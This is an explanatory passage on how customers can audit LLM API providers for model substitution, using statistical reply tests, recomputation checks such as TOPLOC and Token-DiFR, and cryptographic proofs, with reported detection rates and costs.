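z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σ σ_t²)

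Here *s*_t measures how unlikely token *t* is under the model, *H*_t is the expected value of that measure at that point, and σ_t² is its variance. They then choose the temperature that brings the average *z* across the batch closest to zero, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings. Finally, they count the replies with *z* above 3. In one set of tests, more than five such replies out of 200 raised an alarm.

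This is how often 200 requests revealed a substitute for Qwen3.8-27B when replies could be up to 400 tokens long:

| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model from the same family | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Model from another developer (DeepSeek) | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Previous version, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Previous version, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

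The smaller model is nearly always caught at 10%. The detection rate falls to 83% when replies are limited to 30 tokens. The last two rows involve the same model, so how a provider serves a substitute can apparently hide it almost completely.

Across 26 honest endpoints, the false alarm rate was never above 6.9%. An audit cost less than $0.16 and also needed a few minutes on a GPU. But in 99% of audits with long replies, the test flagged a provider that openly adds its own system prompt. The company should therefore ask a flagged provider about its settings before accusing it of anything.

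Mei and colleagues adapted two older methods to allow for the same range of honest settings, but neither detected any of the 10% substitutions. One was Gao and colleagues' test, and the other, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), compares one reply per prompt with many from a trusted copy. The 2025 paper acknowledges that its test was never tried against a provider who knows the method and reroutes the most revealing prompts. Mei and colleagues' prompts at least resemble ordinary traffic, so the company could mix its test questions about contracts with real ones.

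Zhang and colleagues estimate what share of requests a provider diverts to another model. They ask for random digits or strings, because each model produces a characteristic pattern when asked for random output. They then correct for detector errors as described in the section on automated attacks. If the detector flags 2% of the real model's replies, 62% of the smaller model's and 8% of the provider's, the estimated share diverted is (8 − 2) ÷ (62 − 2), or 10%. When a provider diverted 30% of requests, the method detected it 85% of the time on average, with 1.7% false positives. That average covers only pairs of models that the method could tell apart well enough. A provider that suspects a test could easily spot a stream of requests for random digits.

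All of these tests need a trustworthy source of comparison. When a reseller offers a closed model, the developer's own service can provide one. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge and detected all 155 substitutions it tried, with no false alarms on 16 genuine endpoints. With only 16 endpoints, though, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 17%. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that a customer who suspects the developer can only compare new replies with old ones. That comparison can be very sensitive when the service also returns token probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) detected a single step of fine-tuning with requests one token long. However, a customer who has received a smaller model from the first day would see no change.

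### Repeating part of the computation

A checker with the weights can recompute what the model should have done instead of looking for statistical differences. This is faster than generating the reply because the model can process a finished text all at once. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) put the speedup at three to five times.

The results rarely match exactly, even if the provider is honest. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. The order depends on the type of GPU, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different replies. A checker has to allow for such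 differences and still detect when the provider has substituted a cheaper model.

In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) compare the largest activations, which rounding affects least. For every 32 tokens, the provider packs the 128 largest values in the model's last layer into a 258-byte record. The checker recomputes the values and allows up to 38 serious mismatches. Honest runs on different GPUs and software produced at most 28 mismatches, altered system prompts at least 67, and different models at least 125, so the method made no errors in these tests. Creating the record took 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking it took 81 milliseconds. Ong and colleagues warn that the margin is much smaller when the provider runs the model at eight bits.

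A dishonest provider can get around this check by having the smaller model write the reply, then having the large model process the finished text to produce a valid record. The record shows only that the large model read the reply. The provider could still save a good deal this way, because Karvonen and colleagues estimate that reading is three to five times as fast as writing. They nonetheless argue that the provider would save nothing, because it still has to run the large model.

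Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, closes this gap by checking the choice of each token. Serving software commonly adds a random number to every possible token's score and picks the highest total. If the provider uses a random seed that the checker knows, the checker can generate the same random numbers and should nearly always pick the same token. Where the choices differ, the checker measures

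gap = total for the checker's token − total for the provider's token

Suppose a reply gives the payment period as 60 days, and the checker's totals are 8.2 for "30" and 8.1 for "60". Rounding could easily explain that gap of 0.1. A gap of 4 would be suspicious, and many large gaps would be strong evidence of a different model.

More than 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. With 300 tokens, the method distinguished a four-bit version of the model from the original with an AUROC above 0.999. A smaller change, storing the model's working memory of the conversation at eight bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one model, the smallest changes were still hard to detect when the checker had to allow for several types of GPU. A related method that compares compressed activations needed only two tokens to detect the four-bit version, but it shares TOPLOC's weakness.

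Karvonen and colleagues did not test a smaller model, but it should differ from the original much more than a four-bit copy does, so one long reply would often expose it. If 10% of the company's requests were diverted, checking 29 replies at random would give it a 95% chance of including at least one substituted reply. The company would need a machine that can run the 70-billion-weight model, but only for a few minutes a day.

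Most of this depends on the provider sharing its seeds and its method of choosing tokens. Without them, the company can still turn randomness off and check whether each token was the model's first choice. Karvonen and colleagues tested five providers of Llama 3.1 8B this way. Two matched what they advertised, and three differed more from the reference, at least partly because two of them used an older chat template. A dishonest provider could pass this check by using the real model only for requests with randomness turned off.

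### Proof on demand

A provider of a closed model won't give its weights to a checker. In theory it could prove cryptographically, without revealing the weights, that it ran the agreed model, but this is extremely slow. *From Models to Services* reports that one system takes up to 15 minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights, and Karvonen and colleagues estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply would take about 18 days.

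Newer designs prove less of the computation. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the provider commits to the activations between the model's layers, then proves only a sample of the layers. The proof for TinyLlama, a very small model, took 95 seconds with eight tokens of context and 99 seconds with 16, so proving time depends mostly on the size of the model.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) instead requires proof for only a few replies. The provider publishes a commitment to its model and attaches to each reply a commitment to the scores it used to choose the tokens. An auditor sends ordinary-looking requests, then reveals who they are and demands a proof. By then it is too late for the provider to switch to the real model. This works against providers that try to recognize tests, but to catch one that cheats only certain customers, the auditor needs accounts that look like those customers' accounts.

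*FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes similar proofs for large commercial services, on the grounds that nobody can detect a low rate of substitution from the text alone. Mei and colleagues' results show that this claim is too strong for a substitution rate of 10%, and for 5% with some substitutes, but nobody seems to have shown that a text test works at 1%.

A company that chooses an open-weight model has more options and should ask for them before signing a contract. The invented company could require attested servers, or at least shared seeds, and check 30 random replies a day. If no provider agrees, it can run Mei and colleagues' test every week from its normal account for a few cents, and keep the replies in case it needs to prove a change.
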